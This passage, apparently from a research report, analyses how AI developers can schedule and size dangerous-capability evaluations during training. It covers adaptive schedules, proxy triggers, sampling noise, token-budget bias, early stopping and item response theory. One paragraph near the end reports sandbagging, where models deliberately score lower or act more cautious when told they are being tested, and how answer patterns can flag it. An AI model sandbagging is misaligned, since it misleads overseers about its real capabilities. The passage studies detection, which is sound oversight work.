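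The theorem still applies when the developer has a proxy that equals the trajectory plus an error equally likely in either direction, because the developer can treat the error as part of the unknown. Its conclusion also holds on average over possible trajectories if they follow a Gaussian distribution, as Wasilkowski and Woźniakowski proved in *Can adaption help on the average?* This is related to the earlier finding that surprising results do not change the best schedule for a linear-Gaussian system.

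The theorem concerns the worst case, so an adaptive method can still need fewer evaluations on some trajectories. For example, with a speed limit of 1, a result of 0 at the start and 100 at the end would fix the whole trajectory, and the method could skip its other eight evaluations. The theorem also does not cover detection, because the time of the first crossing is not a linear function of the trajectory. For detection, the bound on the longest gap already limits what an adaptive method can guarantee.

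Novak (1996), in *On the power of adaption*, concluded that whether adaptive methods help depends very much on what one knows about the problem beforehand. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) advises modellers that if adaptive methods clearly work better in some application, a convex and symmetric class describes that application poorly. A developer that favours an adaptive schedule should therefore be able to name the feature of training that breaks the theorem's conditions.

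### Structures that make adaptation pay

A single jump is one such feature. Averaging two trajectories that jump at different times produces a trajectory with two smaller jumps, so the set of trajectories with exactly one jump is not convex. If the developer can test checkpoints in any order, adaptive evaluations can locate the jump much more precisely than fixed ones. Ten fixed evaluations can leave its position uncertain by 9.1 units, while ten adaptive evaluations, each in the middle of the interval that still contains the jump, reduce the uncertainty to 100/2¹⁰, or about a tenth of a unit.

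Castro, Willett and Nowak (2005), in *Faster Rates in Regression Via Active Learning*, analysed the same question for noisy samples of a function and found that adaptive sampling makes the error shrink significantly faster in some settings, but not in all. *Optimal Sampling Density for Nonparametric Regression* (2021) explains that it does not improve the rate when the function is known only to be smooth. That paper also tested a scheme that in theory learns faster on suitable subsets of smooth functions, but the advantage did not appear at moderate sample sizes. A developer who can run only ten evaluations has an even smaller sample, and so should not rely on gains that the theory predicts only for very large ones.

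The same search by halving works when a trajectory only rises. In the earlier example of 100 saved checkpoints with the last one over the danger threshold, seven noiseless tests are always enough to find the first checkpoint over it, because seven tests can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities and six only 64. If the tests were all chosen in advance, it would take 99 to guarantee the same answer.

The developer might do better still by using the scores themselves, not only whether they exceed the threshold. For example, if the score at checkpoint 50 is just below the threshold, checkpoint 55 may be a better next choice than 75. But the guarantee doesn't improve without further assumptions. For the related problem of finding where a function equals zero, *Topological complexity of zero-finding* (Novak and Wozniakowski, 1996) showed that halving is optimal if the algorithm can use only certain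 arithmetic operations.

Halving can fail in two ways. If each test has a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of seven sends the search in the wrong direction. And if the trajectory can fall back below the threshold, the search finds a crossing but not necessarily the first. Suppose a model is over the threshold from checkpoint 12 to 20 and again from 70 onwards. The model is under the threshold at checkpoint 50, so the search moves to later checkpoints and finds the crossing at 70 instead of the one at 12.

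Knowing that the trajectory only rises helps a developer investigate a crossing after an evaluation has revealed it, but it does not reduce the worst-case detection delay, because the search works only on saved checkpoints. If checkpoint 30 was safe and checkpoint 40 is not, testing at most four of the saved checkpoints between them shows where the crossing occurred, and therefore which of the model's recent actions need the closest review.

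Another structure could help developers choose which tests to run, rather than when to run them. Krieg, Novak and Ullrich describe unknown non-negative numbers arranged like a family tree, in which no number is larger than its parent and the total is at most 1. With *n* measurements, a simple adaptive method has an error of at most 1/(*n* + 3). The error of any fixed method shrinks no faster than 1/(√*n* log *n*), because it can't follow the branches where the large numbers lie. The set of all such trees is convex but not symmetric. A family of tests would have a similar structure if a model's ability at a hard task never exceeded its ability at the simpler task on which it builds. After a failure at the simple task, the developer could skip the tests of tasks that build on it, and unlike halving, this works during the run.

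*On the power of adaption and randomization 2* (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, 2026) shows that, for convex sets in general, a method that chooses *n* measurements adaptively and at random is at most 27*n* times as accurate as a fixed method with 2*n* − 1 measurements. For *n* = 10, the adaptive method could still be up to 270 times as accurate as a fixed method with 19 measurements. The bound is useful for studying how errors shrink as the number of measurements grows, but it rules out very little at ten evaluations.

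*The Cost of Deterministic, Adaptive, Automatic Algorithms* (2013) obtains guarantees for adaptive methods by assuming that the function lies in a cone. A cone contains every positive multiple of each of its members, so the assumption restricts a function's shape but not its size. In evaluation scheduling, a developer might assume that the sharpest change in the trajectory is at most some fixed multiple of the variation seen across a few widely spaced evaluations. The developer could then look for sharp changes where it had already seen some variation. However, the assumption fails when a brief episode of bad behaviour interrupts an otherwise flat trajectory, which is one of the cases that matter most.

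### The cost of a wrong belief

Methods that exploit structure usually require knowing its details. *Adaptivity to Noise Parameters in Nonparametric Active Learning* (2017) notes that Castro and Nowak's influential 2008 analysis of adaptive sampling assumed that the relevant parameters were known. In *Active Regression by Stratification* (2014), the best allocation depends on unknown quantities, which the algorithm estimates in an early stage before it allocates the remaining samples. A developer can't do the same during a training run, because early evaluations sample only the early part of the trajectory.

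Misjudging where the fast stretch lies can produce more error than spacing evaluations evenly. In the earlier two-speed random walk, the fast stretch covers 10 units in a run of 100. Suppose the developer expects it in the wrong place and concentrates its ten evaluations there. The real fast stretch then has only 0.053 evaluations per unit and contributes 9,500 to the summed error. The stretch that the developer expected to be fast contributes 9.5 and the remaining 80 units contribute 760, so the total is about 10,270, almost twice the error of even spacing.

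The developer can protect itself by spacing half of the evaluations evenly and placing the other half according to its belief.

| Schedule | Summed error if the belief is right | Summed error if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 5,450 | 5,450 |
| Belief only | 1,805 | 10,270 |
| Half and half | 2,190 | 7,090 |

The mixture keeps most of the gain when the belief is right and avoids about two-thirds of the extra error when it is wrong. If the belief is either right or entirely wrong, as in the table, the schedule with the lowest expected error depends on the probability that the belief is right: even spacing below about 33%, the mixture between 33% and 89%, and the belief-only schedule above 89%.

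A general bound explains why the mixture is safe. Let *nₑ(t)* be the density of evaluations if the whole budget goes to even spacing, and *n_b(t)* the density if it all follows the belief. Giving a share *θ* of the budget to even spacing produces the density

*n(t) = θnₑ(t) + (1 − θ)n_b(t)*.

This is never less than *θnₑ(t)*. The summed error is the integral of *σ(t)²/(2n(t))*, so it can't exceed the error of even spacing divided by *θ*. For the same reason, it can't exceed the error of the belief-only schedule divided by 1 − *θ*:

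*E_mix ≤ min( E_even/θ, E_belief/(1 − θ) )*.

With an equal split, the mixture therefore has at most twice the error of the better pure schedule, for any *σ(t)*. This matters most when the belief-only schedule leaves a long stretch with almost no evaluations. If that stretch turns out to be fast, the belief-only schedule's error has no upper limit, while the mixture's is still at most twice that of even spacing.

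Because 1/*n* is convex, the mixture's error is also at most the weighted average of the two pure errors, *θE_even + (1 − θ)E_belief*. With the wrong belief, this bound is 7,860, not far above the actual error of 7,090.

A developer that can put a probability on its belief can calculate the best schedule directly, by making the density of evaluations proportional to the square root of the expected value of *σ(t)²*. If the belief has a 50% chance of being right, and the fast stretch is otherwise equally likely to be anywhere else, the best schedule puts about 2.4 evaluations in the suspected stretch, compared with 5.3 if the developer were certain. Its expected error is about 4,520. The half-and-half mixture is nearly as good, with an expected error of about 4,640, and does not require the developer to know the probability.

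For detection, the corresponding guarantee is a limit on the longest delay. A floor that uses a share *θ* of the budget limits the delay to *T*/(*θB*) whatever the trigger does, because extra evaluations never lengthen a gap. In the earlier example, this limit was 20 units.

### Three ways for a trigger to fail

In the earlier example, the trigger combined with a floor did better than even spacing as long as it missed fewer than 37.5% of crossings. But a developer may have seen only a handful of crossings, too few to estimate the miss rate. If a trigger caught all of five past crossings, a true miss rate as high as 45% would be consistent with that result at the usual 95% confidence level. The developer would need seven crossings without a miss to rule out a rate of 37.5%, and 14 to rule out 20%. The floor could be dropped only if the trigger missed no more than about one crossing in 30,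 and confirming that would take 89 crossings without a miss.

The record may also be biased. If the developer ran full evaluations mainly when the trigger fired, it would have had little chance to discover crossings the trigger missed, so the measured miss rate would be too low. Floor evaluations avoid this bias because their timing does not depend on the proxy. They are therefore the developer's best source of evidence on whether the trigger works, and they can also catch crossings it misses.

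False alarms can use up the budget. In the earlier example, they outnumber the five evaluations reserved for them in about 38% of runs, and in 11% they use up the reserve by the halfway point. These figures assume that the developer knows the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is twice what the developer assumed, false alarms outnumber the reserved evaluations in 93% of runs and use them up by halfway in 56%. Alarms may also cluster, for example after a change in the training data, and clustering makes the reserve more likely to run out early.

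The earlier solution, a trigger level that depends on the time and budget left, requires the developer to know how often alarms will come. A simpler safeguard is to release the reserve gradually. Suppose floor evaluations run at units 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and one triggered evaluation becomes available at units 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, with unused ones carried forward. If an alarm comes when none is available, the developer waits for the next release or floor evaluation, which is never more than 10 units away. A trigger that fires constantly produces ten evenly spaced evaluations, so even a uselessly noisy proxy leaves the developer no worse off than even spacing would. The safeguard does not help if the proxy fails to trigger an evaluation when it should.

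The trigger is more likely to fail to fire if the link between the proxy and the target changes. Suppose that during pre-training, one point on a short benchmark corresponded to one point of dangerous capability, and the developer set the trigger to fire when the benchmark rose 5 points. If one benchmark point corresponds to 3 points of capability during reinforcement learning, the trigger fires only after capability has risen 15 points. The proxy's past accuracy doesn't protect against this, because it describes the old relation. If the trigger would miss every crossing after such a change and 20% of crossings otherwise, its overall miss rate exceeds 37.5% once the chance of a change exceeds about 22%.

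The developer can check the link at each floor evaluation by comparing the result with the value predicted from the proxy. A large discrepancy suggests that the developer should stop relying on the trigger and return to even spacing. But with a floor evaluation every 20 units, the developer may discover a change in the link up to 20 units late, and a crossing may have happened by then.

### Learning the dynamics from earlier runs

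Someone who favours adaptive schedules could reply that developers can learn the dynamics from records of earlier training runs. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) applies a version of this idea to a related problem. An organization regularly retrains a model, such as one that recommends medical treatments, and must decide when to replace the version in use, although each replacement may be worse than the last. The organization sets the timetable in advance, aiming to maximize average performance while keeping the expected number of harmful updates to at most *ε*.

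Their theory models performance as a diffusion, a continuous random walk with an upward trend. The trend *μ* and the volatility *σ* may change over the run, but only in a predetermined way. After a wait of *h* periods, the chance that the new version is worse than the old one is approximately

*Φ(−μ√h/σ)*,

where *Φ* is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If *μ* is half of *σ*, the chance is 16% after 4 periods and 2.3% after 16. Over a long run of *T* periods, the best waiting time is approximately *(2σ²/μ²) log(T/ε)*. Because of the logarithm, making the limit on harmful updates ten times stricter adds a fixed amount to each wait instead of making it ten times as long.

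This timetable would be a poor guide to evaluations. Zhou and colleagues recommend waiting longer where performance is more volatile, because a hasty update is then more likely to do harm, but tracking a more volatile trajectory requires more frequent evaluations. Their method of learning a timetable from past runs transfers better to evaluations than the timetable itself.

The method is a dynamic programme that does not require the diffusion model. It treats each checkpoint as a point on a line and each possible waiting period as a link between two points. From past runs, it estimates the average performance during each waiting period and the share of runs in which the later version was worse than the earlier one. It then moves along the line, recording the best total performance achievable at each checkpoint for each amount of risk used. To schedule evaluations, a developer could replace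 both estimates with the average squared error that built up between each pair of checkpoints in past runs, and limit the number of links instead of the risk.

Zhou and colleagues simulated 400 training runs of a treatment-recommendation model, with 60 checkpoints each. In the setting with the clearest improvement and a limit of 0.01 expected harmful updates, their timetable achieved 82% of the benefit of updating at every checkpoint, compared with 53% for the best regular interval. They also built 500 training runs, with 46 checkpoints each, from the data of a large trial of aspirin for stroke patients. Their method did at least as well as regular intervals and two other rules in all four settings.

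But the method was bound to do at least as well as the competing rules in this comparison, because the programme searches over all possible timetables, including theirs, and Zhou and colleagues scored the timetables on the same runs they had used to choose them. The size of the advantage is informative but probably overstated, since a timetable chosen to fit certain runs will usually do less well on new ones. The 500 stroke-trial runs also resampled the same patients in a shuffled order, so they could not test whether what is learned in one period holds in a later one. A separate simulation did score the chosen timetables against exact values, and the results matched the theory closely, but its data came from the random walk that the theory assumes.

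Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The diffusion is a simplified description of learning, and a timetable that meets the risk limit on past data may exceed it in practice unless the developer allows for estimation error. The risk limit also counts harmful updates regardless of severity. For dangerous capabilities, it would treat a slight crossing of the threshold the same as a drastic one.

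The amount of data is a bigger obstacle for evaluation scheduling. To estimate the error between every pair of checkpoints, a developer needs a full evaluation of all 100 checkpoints in each past run, ten times the budget in the running example. It also needs many runs. For values between 0 and 1, Zhou and colleagues show that, with probability 1 − *δ*, all the estimates from *N* past runs are within

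*√( log(2(T + M)/δ) / (2N) )*

of the truth, where *M* = *T*(*T* − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. With 100 checkpoints, 95% confidence and ten past runs, this is 0.78, which is almost the whole scale. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 610 runs. The bound is cautious and typical errors would be smaller, but no developer has hundreds of frontier training runs to learn from.

More past runs would not help if they differed from the next one. The bound assumes that past and future runs are independent draws from the same distribution, but developers change the model size, data and training tasks between generations. A developer's most reliable information about the coming run may be its own plan, such as when reinforcement learning will start or new tasks will be added. The developer can place extra evaluations around those points, or follow a timetable learned from older runs, and limit the risk by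 spacing half of its evaluations evenly. If the trajectory behaves like a random walk, the tracking error is then at most double what it would be with all the evaluations evenly spaced, even if the timetable is completely misleading.

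## How much error one evaluation carries

Most of the calculations so far treated the result of a full evaluation as exact. In practice, a developer that uses its latest result as its estimate for the current model faces three sources of error. The first is sampling noise, because an evaluation has a limited number of trials and chance decides the outcome of some. The second is weak elicitation, which usually biases the result downwards because the testers have not brought out everything the model can do. The third is drift, the change in the model since the evaluation.

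If the evaluation had *n* trials and the trajectory is a random walk, the expected squared error *s* units later is

*v/n + b² + σ²s*,

where *v* is the variance of a single trial and *b* is the shortfall from weak elicitation. More trials reduce only the first term, more effort per trial only the second, and more frequent evaluations only the third. All of these draw on the same evaluation budget.

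### Sampling noise and rare successes

If a model's true success rate is *p*, its score over *n* independent trials has a standard error of *√(p(1 − p)/n)*. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. When the true rate is 50%, that is within 9.8 percentage points for 100 trials and 4.4 points for 500. At the same rate, two 100-trial evaluations of one checkpoint will differ by 10 points or more about one time in six, so a developer could easily mistake noise for progress.

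Rare successes take far more trials to detect and measure. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing all 100 trials, and it takes 299 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Estimating that rate to within half its value takes about 1,520 trials, compared with 15 for a rate of 50%. A developer would need at least 1.5 million ordinary completions to have a 95% chance of seeing one case of a behaviour as rare as the planted security flaws in Claude Mythos Preview, which occurred in fewer than 0.0002% of completions.

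These figures assume the trials are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task usually are not. Suppose 100 trials consist of ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model always solves five of the tasks and never solves the other five. The repeats then add no information, and the score has a half-width of 31 points as a measure of ability on tasks of that kind. AISI allows for this in its estimates of cyber ability by resampling both tasks and runs to calculate the uncertainty. A developer can avoid part of the problem by using the same tasks at every checkpoint, because an unusually easy selection then raises every score and has little effect on the differences between checkpoints.

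### The bias from small token budgets

An evaluation can underestimate a model by allowing it too few tokens, and running more trials does not correct that error. AISI measured how the limit on tokens per attempt changes a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. On one simulated network attack, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model could succeed with fewer than 30 million tokens.

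The effect extends beyond cyber tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind these findings, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that bigger token budgets brought large gains in several fields, including mathematics. But on a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. A score that is still rising when the tokens run out is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

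A constant bias would still delay detection. If a score rises by one point per unit of training and the token limit hides eight points, the developer detects a threshold crossing eight units late, however often it tests. A growing bias would also make progress look slower than it is. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, and that the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI compared different models, not checkpoints of one run, but a fixed token limit could hide progress during training in the same way.

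With a fixed number of tokens, running fewer, longer attempts can give a more accurate estimate. Suppose a developer has 5 billion tokens, enough for either 500 attempts limited to 10 million tokens each or 100 attempts limited to 50 million, and the lower limit reduces the measured success rate by 8 percentage points. At a success rate near 50%, the typical error is 8.3 points for the short attempts, nearly all of it bias, and 5 points for the long ones.

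### Many small evaluations or a few large ones

Once the developer has decided how much effort each trial needs, it has to divide the trials between evaluations. Suppose it has *N* trials in all, splits them equally between *B* evenly spaced evaluations, and uses the latest result as its estimate. Each evaluation has *N/B* trials, so its sampling variance is *vB/N*. The gap between evaluations is *T/B* units, and the average squared drift of a random walk over that gap is *σ²T/(2B)*. Leaving aside elicitation bias, which is the same for every split, the mean squared error is

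*σ²T/(2B) + vB/N*.

The first term falls as *B* increases and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero makes the two terms equal and gives

*B = √(σ²TN/(2v))*.

For example, suppose a run lasts 100 units, with 2,000 trials in total and *σ²* = 0.0004, so that the true success rate typically moves by 2 percentage points per unit. The variance of a pass-or-fail trial is *p(1 − p)*, which is at most 0.25. With *v* = 0.25, the best plan is about 13 evaluations of about 158 trials each, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5.6 percentage points.

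| Evaluations | Trials in each | Error from noise (points) | Error from drift (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 200 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 13 | 154 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 100 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 40 | 50 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

Running anywhere from 10 to 20 evaluations gives nearly the same error. The smallest achievable mean squared error is *√(2σ²Tv/N)*, where *N* is the total number of trials, so the typical error falls with the fourth root of *N*, and halving it takes 16 times as many trials.

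A fixed set-up cost favours fewer evaluations. If preparing each checkpoint costs as much as *k* trials, the sampling term becomes *vB/(N − kB)*. The error is still smallest with 158 trials per evaluation, whatever the value of *k*, so the developer should run as many evaluations of that size as it can afford. If *k* is 100, this is about 8 evaluations, with a typical error of 6.5 points. If *k* is 500, it is 3, with an error of 9 points. Fine-tuning a checkpoint so that it shows its full ability is one such set-up cost, so good elicitation can make frequent evaluation expensive even when trials are cheap.

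The calculation uses only the latest result. A developer that knows the dynamics could combine each result with the earlier ones, using the equations for linear-Gaussian systems. Thirteen evaluations would then give an error of about 5.2 points. Without a set-up cost, the best plan would be to spread the trials as thinly as possible, running 20 at every checkpoint, which would give an error of about 4.7 points. With a set-up cost of 100 trials, the best plan is about ten evaluations of 100 trials each. The case for large, infrequent evaluations therefore depends mostly on set-up costs, at least when the goal is to track a common behaviour. If the success rate were 1%, 20 trials would usually produce no successes.

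### Using a proxy to reduce noise

A proxy can also reduce the sampling noise within an evaluation, if the developer can score it on the same test items. Suppose each of *n* items has a costly result *Y* and a cheap score *Z*, and that the developer knows the proxy's mean *μ* because it has run the proxy on a very large pool of similar items. If the sample has an unusually high average proxy score, it probably contains easy items, so the developer should lower its estimate. The corrected estimate is

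*Ȳ − β(Z̄ − μ)*,

where *Ȳ* and *Z̄* are the averages over the sample and *β* is the covariance of *Y* and *Z* divided by the variance of *Z*. Statisticians call *Z* a control variate. With a correlation of *ρ* between *Y* and *Z* across items, the variance falls to *1 − ρ²* of its former value. At *ρ* = 0.8 this is 36%, equivalent to having 2.8 times as many trials. At *ρ* = 0.3 it is 91%, which is hardly worth the trouble.

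If the developer runs the proxy on only *M* extra items, the fraction of variance remaining is *1 − ρ²M/(M + n)*. With *ρ* = 0.8 and *n* = 100 costly trials, 100 extra proxy scores reduce the variance to 68% of its original value, and 1,000 reduce it to 42%.

Prediction-powered inference applies the same idea to evaluations in which people grade some answers and an automatic grader grades many more. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) describes the method, which starts with the automatic grader's average score and corrects for its average error on the answers that people also graded. This removes the grader's bias, but a poor grader can make the estimate noisier than one based on the human grades alone. The method therefore weights the automatic grades by *λ*, which is set near zero when they are uninformative.

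Measured gains have been smaller than a correlation of 0.8 would give. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) reports that using a control variate to evaluate news summaries reduced error only as much as collecting 6% more human judgments would, or 15% more when the judges were asked a better question. In *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), a newer method narrowed the confidence intervals for two question-answering models to 78% and 71% of their usual width. A width of 71% means half the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7.

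For agent tests, the cheap score could come from an attempt with a low token limit. The developer would run short attempts at many tasks and long attempts at a random sample of them, and the correction would account for successes that the short attempts miss. AISI is developing methods to forecast results at high token budgets from cheaper runs, but says it is still an open question whether this is possible.

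The correlation in these formulas is across test items at a single checkpoint. Scheduling depends on the correlation between changes in the proxy and changes in the trajectory over training. Suppose the model usually fails tasks with low proxy scores, so that *ρ* is 0.8. If its chance of success then rises by 20 points on every task while the proxy scores stay the same, the correlation across tasks can remain about 0.8 even though the proxy did not detect the change. The training loss might follow the trajectory closely, but it is a single number per checkpoint, so it cannot show whether a sample of tasks was unusually easy. A control variate therefore makes each evaluation more precise without indicating when to run the next one. In the example above, reducing *v* to 36% of its value would change the best plan to about 21 evaluations of 95 trials and lower the typical error from 5.6 to 4.4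 points.

### Stopping an evaluation when it is precise enough

Another way to save trials is to stop an evaluation once its result is good enough. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes optstop, an open-source tool from AISI that does this. As results arrive, a statistical model estimates the score and a 97% credible interval, a range that contains the true score with 97% probability if the model's assumptions hold. It treats test items as different but related, so that results on some items inform the estimates for others. The tool applies two stopping rules, both to repeated attempts at one item and to the evaluation as a whole:

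- The precision rule stops sampling when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, by default 5 points, or 2.5 on either side.
- The stabilization rule stops sampling when the interval has almost ceased to narrow. The tool fits a line to the most recent widths and checks that its slope is close to zero and is not becoming steeper.

When successes are rare, an early run of failures can make an estimate near zero look more precise than it is. So when the estimated score is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and requires the slope to be five times closer to zero.

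Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring with low, middling and high scores. The three pass-or-fail settings used public benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The other six used a writing benchmark with strict, moderate or generous limits on answer length, scored either in whole points from 0 to 10 or on a continuous scale. Each setting had about 200 items with ten attempts at each. Pilditch ran all of the planned trials, recorded when optstop would have stopped, and compared the estimate at that point with the final one from the same run. Optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. The early and final estimates differed by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, and by 2.2 at most.

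The saving depends heavily on the plan used for comparison. Ten attempts at each of 200 items is generous for a target of ±2.5 points. Pilditch also ran smaller tests, with five attempts at each of 100 items, on partly different benchmarks.

| Planned trials | Precision target (points) | Scoring | Trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items × 10 | ±2.5 | Pass or fail | 59–84% |
| 200 items × 10 | ±2.5 | Whole points, 0–10 | 57–92% |
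| 200 items × 10 | ±2.5 | Continuous | 93–97% |
| 100 items × 5 | ±2.5 | Pass or fail | 46–52% |
| 100 items × 5 | ±2.5 | Continuous | 80% |
| 100 items × 5 | ±10 | Pass or fail | 87–95% |

The saving across the smaller tests was 59.5% at the stricter target. In the main experiment, every pass-or-fail test needed at least 318 trials, so a developer that had planned one attempt at each of the 200 items would probably have saved nothing. Pilditch also checked samples fixed in advance at the size where optstop stopped. For pass-or-fail and continuous scores, those samples came within 1.7 points of the full result on average, about as close as optstop did. Optstop's main contribution is therefore to find a large enough sample size when the evaluator doesn't know it beforehand.

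The default target is also stricter than necessary for tracking a model over training. The best plan above used evaluations of 158 trials, with a half-width of nearly 8 points, because the model would soon have drifted too far for a more precise result to be worth the extra trials. A developer could loosen the target to match and use the saved trials to evaluate more checkpoints. AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that leaner designs save fewer trials, but that each saved trial is worth more when trials are long and expensive.

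The evidence is weakest for rare successes. None of the nine settings had a score low enough to activate the safeguard, so Pilditch tested it on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. The tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7% without the safeguard, but ran for 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it. However, he had set the safeguard to activate below 10%. The default is 1%, so an early overestimate of 2.7% might have kept it from activating. In another simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A developer using optstop to test for dangerous capabilities should raise the activation level and set a minimum number of trials.

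### Choosing the most informative test items

Instead of running fewer attempts, evaluators can choose items that reveal more about the model. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives each model an ability *θ* and each item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The chance that the model passes is

*P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*.

The information an item provides about *θ* is *a²P(1 − P)*. It is greatest when the model has an even chance of passing and the item sharply separates strong models from weak ones. After each answer, an adaptive test updates its estimate of *θ* and gives the most informative remaining item. Unlike optstop, it needs a bank of items with difficulty and discrimination already estimated from many other models' results.

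In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied this method to six safety benchmarks and counted how many items it needed to rank models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.90). It needed 6 of 5,694 items on one benchmark and 78 of 1,273 on a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons. But random samples did just as well on a benchmark of harmful requests. On the largest benchmark, random samples reached 0.90 with about 556 of 11,435 items, while the adaptive test had not reached it after 3,000.

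A small sample of any kind is enough for a rough ranking, which accounts for much of the reported saving. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared adaptive tests with random samples of the same size, using results from 192 models on eight benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% at 25 items, and at 50 items random samples did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

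Small changes between checkpoints of one model are also harder to measure than differences between models from different developers. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) found that 100 well-chosen items could estimate almost every finished model's score to within 4 points, but *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) applied the same approach to checkpoints during pre-training and got noisier estimates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest short tests for monitoring checkpoints, but warn that the same items may not stay informative for future models. A developer could reduce this risk by including a random sample of items in every test.

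Item response theory can also help detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models in a prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This raised their safety scores, whereas sandbagging lowers a capability score, but both make a model look safer than it is. When the models changed their behaviour on only some items, their answer patterns were improbable enough that the method flagged at least 80% of cases, while also flagging 10% of normal models. It caught only 35% of cases when the models changed their behaviour on every item. Comparing each model's ability with an earlier estimate caught most of the rest, but this comparison would be harder to interpret during training, because training also changes ability.

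### Repeated looks at a danger threshold

Sampling noise becomes a larger problem when a developer repeatedly compares results with a danger threshold. Suppose the model stays just below the threshold throughout training, and the developer sets the alarm level so that each evaluation has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over ten independent evaluations, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. To bring that down to 5%, the developer would have to reduce the chance per evaluation to about 0.5%. With 158 trials per evaluation and a threshold near 50%, the alarm level would have to rise from 6.5 to about 10 percentage points above the threshold, so the developer would detect real crossings later.

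Since a missed crossing is usually worse than a false alarm, retesting may be a better solution. The developer can keep the lower alarm level and repeat the evaluation with new trials whenever a result exceeds it. If the developer acts only when both results exceed that level, the chance of a false alarm over ten evaluations falls to about 2.5%. As long as the model stays below the threshold, the retests add an average of half an evaluation to those ten. A real but slight crossing may not trigger a second alarm, so the developer should treat even an unconfirmed alarm as a reason to evaluate again soon.

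The same problem arises within a single evaluation if the developer checks the score as trials come in and stops when it seems conclusive. With five equally spaced looks at the data, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 14%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends Pocock's correction, a standard method from clinical trials that uses the same stricter cut-off at every look to keep the overall error rate at 5%. For five looks, the developer would require a result 2.41 standard errors from the threshold instead of 1.96. The developer must set the maximum number of looks in advance.

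With this correction, the developer can safely stop as soon as the score is clearly above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 50% and the true success rate is 20%, an evaluation of up to 160 trials, with results checked at ten points, would usually stop within the first 32. If the true rate were near the threshold, the evaluation would tend to use all 160, so most trials would go to checkpoints where the result is in doubt. Without the correction, a developer that stops as soon as the model looks safe will too often declare a dangerous model safe.

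## Whether cheap measurements predict costly ones

In the earlier example, a trigger had to catch more than about 62% of crossings to beat evenly spaced evaluations. Whether a real proxy can do that depends on how closely it follows the full evaluation within a single training run. A proxy might predict the model's current ability, how much that ability has changed since the last full evaluation, or whether it is approaching a danger threshold. A trigger depends on the last two predictions, but most studies examine the first, usually by comparing finished models. None of the studies below compares a proxy with dangerous-capability evaluations during a frontier training run.

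### Pre-training loss

Measuring the loss takes almost no extra compute, even on text held out from training, which gives the validation loss. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and carries the same information.) Developers can predict the loss of a large model quite reliably from smaller ones, so many researchers have tried to predict abilities from loss. In the best case, the score *y* on a task follows

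*y = a·e^(cL) + b*,

where *L* is the validation loss and researchers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from smaller models.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a close fit to this kind of formula for only 18 (39%). On each of the other 28, larger models did worse, scores rose and then fell, results were too noisy to fit or showed no trend, or scores stayed flat and then rose sharply. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had described such sudden rises as "emergent" abilities, on which models below a certain size scored close to chance. Such an ability could pass a danger threshold without any unusual change in the loss.

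The relation between loss and benchmark scores also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text. On a common-sense benchmark, both groups followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text. When they measured it on computer code instead, one group appeared to reach much higher scores at the same loss. On a question-answering benchmark, switching from web text to code reversed which group looked better.

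Loss may work better within one run. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small training runs can predict, describes a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stays the same, even across models of different sizes and designs. The curve relating ability to loss could still be irregular. If ability depends only on loss, a developer that has already seen the whole curve can use it to find the current level of ability, whatever the curve's shape. But if the curve is flat and then jumps, a developer that has seen only the flat part cannot tell from it where the jump will come.

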